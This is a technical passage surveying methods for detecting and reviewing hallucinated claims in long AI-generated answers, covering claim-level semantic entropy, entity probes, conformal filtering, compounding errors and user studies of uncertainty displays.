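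Comparing whole pages by meaning doesn't help either. Two samples of the same biography may cover different events, in which case neither entails the other. If ten samples all differ this way, they form ten clusters, and the semantic entropy is 2.303 (ln 10) whether or not the pages are accurate. Researchers therefore score the parts of a long answer separately.

### Claim-level semantic entropy

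One could regenerate each sentence from the text before it and see whether the meaning changes. Farquhar and colleagues found that this measures the wrong thing. The new sentence may describe a person's family where the old one described their profession, and the entropy is then high even if the model knows both facts. They fix the subject by turning each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into factual claims, each written as its own sentence.
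2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim would answer. The questions may not contain facts from the claim or ask for a yes or no.
3. The original model sees the preceding text and answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, software groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

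Averaging over questions can hide a doubtful detail within a claim, just as averaging over claims hides a doubtful claim within a page. For example, six questions might test the claim that a painter moved to Lyon in 1931. One asks for the year, and the model answers 1931, 1928 and 1934. The claim and the first answer form a cluster of two and the other answers each stand alone, so the entropy is 1.04, out of a maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. If the other five questions all ask for the city and every answer is Lyon, the claim's average score is only 0.17. Splitting the city and the year into two claims would reduce the problem. Farquhar and colleagues call question writing the main source of errors in their procedure, because the questions sometimes miss obvious aspects of a claim.

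They also loosened the test for equal meaning. Two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so "1931" and "March 1931" fall into the same cluster. Because GPT-4 often declined to answer, they set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

For a page with thirty claims, the procedure takes 60 requests to generate questions and 540 new answers. The answers are short, but each request includes the text so far. Leaving that text out would save computation, but many questions would lose their context. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), which also scores individual facts by resampling, points out that a sentence's truth can depend on the sentences before it.

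### The 2024 biography test

Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other detailed coverage. The biographies were paragraph-length, averaging 442 characters. By hand, the researchers marked 45 of the 150 claims in them as false, or about two per biography, so a rule that escalated every biography with an error might have escalated nearly all of them.

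Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than two alternatives. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), showed GPT-4 the newly sampled answers, asked it ten times whether the original answer was true, and used the share of "yes" replies. This version needs the same extra answers as semantic entropy, so it doesn't save computation.

The best method depended on the review budget. When the researchers removed fewer than 20% of the claims, removing those with the highest semantic entropy left the most accurate set. At 20% (30 claims) and above, P(True) did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance because there were so few claims, with several about each person. The test also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so it shows that claim-level scoring can work but not which score suits a current model.

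### Probes that flag entities

A probe can score every token as the model writes, without the model having to generate more answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to flag false entities, such as invented names, dates and citations. An entity occupies particular tokens, so the probe can score it immediately, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

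To produce training labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the models' long answers. The probe's score for an entity is the highest score of any of its tokens, because an error may be in a single token. For example, only the last two digits may be wrong in "born in 2002". The same rule can produce a score for a sentence.

Obeso and colleagues tested a linear probe and a "LoRA probe", which also adds small trainable components to the model's layers. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the share of false items caught when the threshold also flags 10% of true items.

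| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714; 39% | 0.867; 65% | 0.905; 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.604; 26% | 0.873; 65% | 0.906; 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810; 55% | 0.948; 86% | 0.983; 95% |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.793; 40% | 0.864; 69% | 0.875; 65% |

The probes had a clear advantage on long text. Their result on MATH is surprising, since they were not trained on mathematics and the trivia probes discussed earlier were close to chance on word problems. The difference may be that the trivia probes read only the question, while these read every token of the solution.

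Part of the advantage may come from the labels. The same automated procedure labelled the training and test answers, so a probe could score better by learning that procedure's biases, which semantic entropy cannot do. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It also counts an entity as false if the search finds too little information, so a probe may partly learn to flag obscure facts.

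Suppose the probe catches 70% of errors at a 10% false alarm rate, and a page has 30 entities, three of them false. The probe flags about two of the false entities and three of the 27 true ones, so the reviewer checks five entities instead of 30 and misses one error. If only one entity on the page is false, about four in five flags are false alarms.

Entity probes can also miss false relations between real entities, such as when a text credits a real physicist with a real prize that someone else won. The labelling procedure sometimes marks a whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues regard these errors as a core limitation.

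They also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token passed a threshold. Without this rule, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy, but reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. A deployer with reviewers could instead let the model finish and send them the flagged text.

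The length of the training text matters more than which model wrote the text. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long text than probes trained on long text, while the reverse transfer lowered AUROC by less than 0.05. Applying a probe on one model to another model's answers usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. A deployer of a closed model could therefore run the finished text through an open model with a probe, though the probes did worse on text from larger models.

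### Conformal filtering of claims

Entropies and probe scores rank claims, but neither gives a guarantee about the claims that nobody checks. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses conformal prediction to provide one. The method removes low-confidence claims from an answer, choosing the cutoff so that the remaining claims are all true with a stated probability.

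The deployer takes n answers whose claims people have already marked true or false, and gives every claim a confidence score. For each answer i, let rᵢ be the confidence of its most confident false claim, or zero if it has none. Removing every claim with a confidence of rᵢ or lower would leave only true claims in that answer. The deployer sorts these n values from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

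⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the cutoff for new answers, where α is the accepted chance of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled answers and α = 0.1, this is the 90th value. If the new answer is exchangeable with the labelled ones, its own r is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so there is at least a 90% chance that the cutoff removes all its false claims.

As with conformal risk control, the guarantee still holds when the score is poor, but the filter removes more true claims. Suppose 15 of the 99 answers contain a false claim with a confidence of 0.98 and the rest have lower values. The 90th value is then 0.98, and the filter removes every claim at or below that confidence, including most of the true ones. Errors that a model repeats in every sample have this effect on a score based on agreement. Labelling also takes a lot of work, since 99 answers with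 30 claims each require 2,970 judgments.

Deleting claims can leave gaps in a text. If reviewers are available, they can check those claims instead, and the 90% guarantee then applies to the claims they don't read.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

Claim-level methods mostly score each claim separately, but the claims in an answer are not independent. Once a model has written a false claim, every later token depends on it. A model that names the wrong university for a scientist may then invent a supervisor there. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure includes the preceding text in the prompt for new answers, so all three answers may follow from the same false premise and agree with each other.

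Chakrabarti (2026) tested semantic entropy on such claims in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. The first two columns of figures below cover answers that contained both true and false claims. The last two give mean semantic entropy for the first claim in an unbroken run of false claims and for the later claims in that run.

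| Model | Next claim false, after a true one | Next claim false, after a false one | Entropy, first false claim | Entropy, later false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 0.255 | 0.167 |

Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later false claims than on the first ones, and there were nearly four times as many later ones (10,900 against 2,858). A review queue ranked by semantic entropy would therefore tend to put the first error in a run ahead of the errors that follow from it. The results don't show how many errors the queue would miss, because that also depends on the entropy of true claims, which the comparison leaves out.

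False claims may also cluster without influencing each other. Neighbouring claims often concern the same subject, and a model with little information about a person's career will get several facts about it wrong. Using only answers with some true claims reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Chakrabarti's intervention is stronger evidence. It compares the model's probability for each possible next token, p_M, with that of a larger reference model, p_O:

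δ = log p_M − log p_O

The spread of δ over the possible tokens measures how unevenly the two models disagree. At the first false claim, both this spread and the model's own entropy rose. The entropy fell halfway back within one token, while the spread took three to five tokens to do the same. Chakrabarti then reduced the spread, without changing the average disagreement, by making tokens with unusual values of δ less likely. This lowered the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. It prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors when applied only between a false claim and the next claim. The method is useful for testing the explanation but impractical as a remedy, because it needs the larger model at every step.

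The paper's title, which suggests that larger models are less reliable, refers to how much accuracy declines within an answer. On one set of prompts, the share of false claims rose from about 21% at the start to 42% at the end for Qwen3-8B, and from about 11% to 28% for Qwen3-32B. The larger model had the steeper relative rise but was more accurate throughout. With either model, a reviewer who checks only the opening paragraphs sees the most reliable part of the answer. A reviewer who confirms that a claim is false should also check the next few claims, even if they have low scores.

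### From claim scores to one decision

A deployer who has to release or escalate a page as a whole must combine its claim scores into one number. Three common rules are to take the maximum, the mean, or the number of claims above a threshold. Suppose three pages have thirty claims each, and each score is the estimated chance that a claim is false.

| Page | Claim scores | Maximum | Mean | Claims above 0.5 |
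|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 at 0.05, one at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1 |
| B | 30 at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 25 at 0.05, five at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 5 |

If a reviewer has time for only one page, ranking pages by maximum score selects A, ranking by mean selects B, and ranking by count selects C. The maximum makes sense if one serious error spoils the page, as a wrong dose would in medical advice. If the scores are calibrated, the mean reflects the expected number of false claims, which is 2.35 for A, 6 for B and 4.25 for C. If they aren't, small errors in many low scores can outweigh one real warning. The count ignores small differences between low scores, but it also treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

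The maximum score on a page also rises with the page's length. If a probe flags 10% of true entities, and the flags are independent, a page with thirty true entities has a 96% chance of at least one flag. Reducing that chance to 10% would mean flagging only about 0.35% of true entities, and the probe would then catch far fewer false ones than the 70% that Obeso and colleagues report. The deployer therefore has to set the threshold using labelled pages of typical length rather than labelled claims.

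Counting the review budget in claims avoids much of the problem. Checking the six claims above 0.5 on pages A and C would find 3.9 errors on average. Checking all thirty claims on page B would find 6, but would take five times the effort. Ranking claims across all pages then makes the best use of limited time, provided reviewers can judge a claim without reading the whole page and respond sensibly to the marks.

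### How finely to show uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how people respond to such marks. The final sample was 192 people without medical jobs, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. Four equal groups each saw a different display: no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or red shading on individual words.

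None of the displays improved people's accuracy. Accuracy was 65.7% without uncertainty information, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with one score, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Shading words raised people's agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0% of cases. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the model was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong, so the shading seems to have raised trust in general without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. This may be because readers took unshaded words as confirmed. The shading was based on token probabilities, which can be high for a false statement. Some participants found it useful for deciding what to check, while others called it visual noise.

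The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They followed links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. The size of the effect on links is uncertain, because the paper also gives rates of 12% for correct answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average to 32%. People who saw the diagram or the single score were also less confident in their own answers.

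The experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail because the displays also differed in other ways. The shading used token probabilities, while the single score and the diagram used verbalized confidence, and each had its own visual design. The scores were also uncalibrated or only partly calibrated, and the questions were hard enough that searching often failed to settle them. One participant reported careful checking and high confidence but got only half the answers right. Professional reviewers with good references might gain more from the same marks.

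### Directing a few checks

Reviewers may do better with a short list of specific things to check than with marks throughout the text. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *U-Lens* with 18 people aged 18 to 26. Each received two long answers by Qwen3-8B, could check five statements in each, and then prepared the text for a teammate. For one answer, labels showed low, medium or high support for each sentence. For the other, the U-Lens system listed doubtful details and relations in order of priority, explained what might be wrong, and suggested how to check it. Both displays used the same model to turn the language model's generation signals into scores.

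| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Quality of the final note, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

People using U-Lens checked the right things far more often, but their judgments were not significantly more accurate. Nearly all of their checks were on real errors, so a 72.5% success rate means they misjudged about a quarter of the errors they checked. The cost rule for escalation includes a term for this kind of reviewer error, which a better uncertainty score doesn't reduce.

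The sample is small, and several of the averages are possible with 16 participants but not with 18. Mei and colleagues also excluded answers that were nearly free of errors, so a deployer with a more accurate model should expect more wasted checks. U-Lens changed the size of the marked passages, the ranking and the explanations at once, so the study can't show which change helped.

U-Lens drew attention to some errors that people would otherwise have missed. In interviews, 13 participants said it highlighted details they would have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. But six worried that following the list broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One said of an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time searching the unmarked text for omissions.

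The study measured how people used their five checks, but not how many errors they left in unmarked text, so it can't show how much this narrowing harms the review. A deployer can measure that harm by adding a few randomly chosen unmarked claims to each reviewer's list. The share of those claims that are false estimates the error rate in the text nobody would otherwise have checked.
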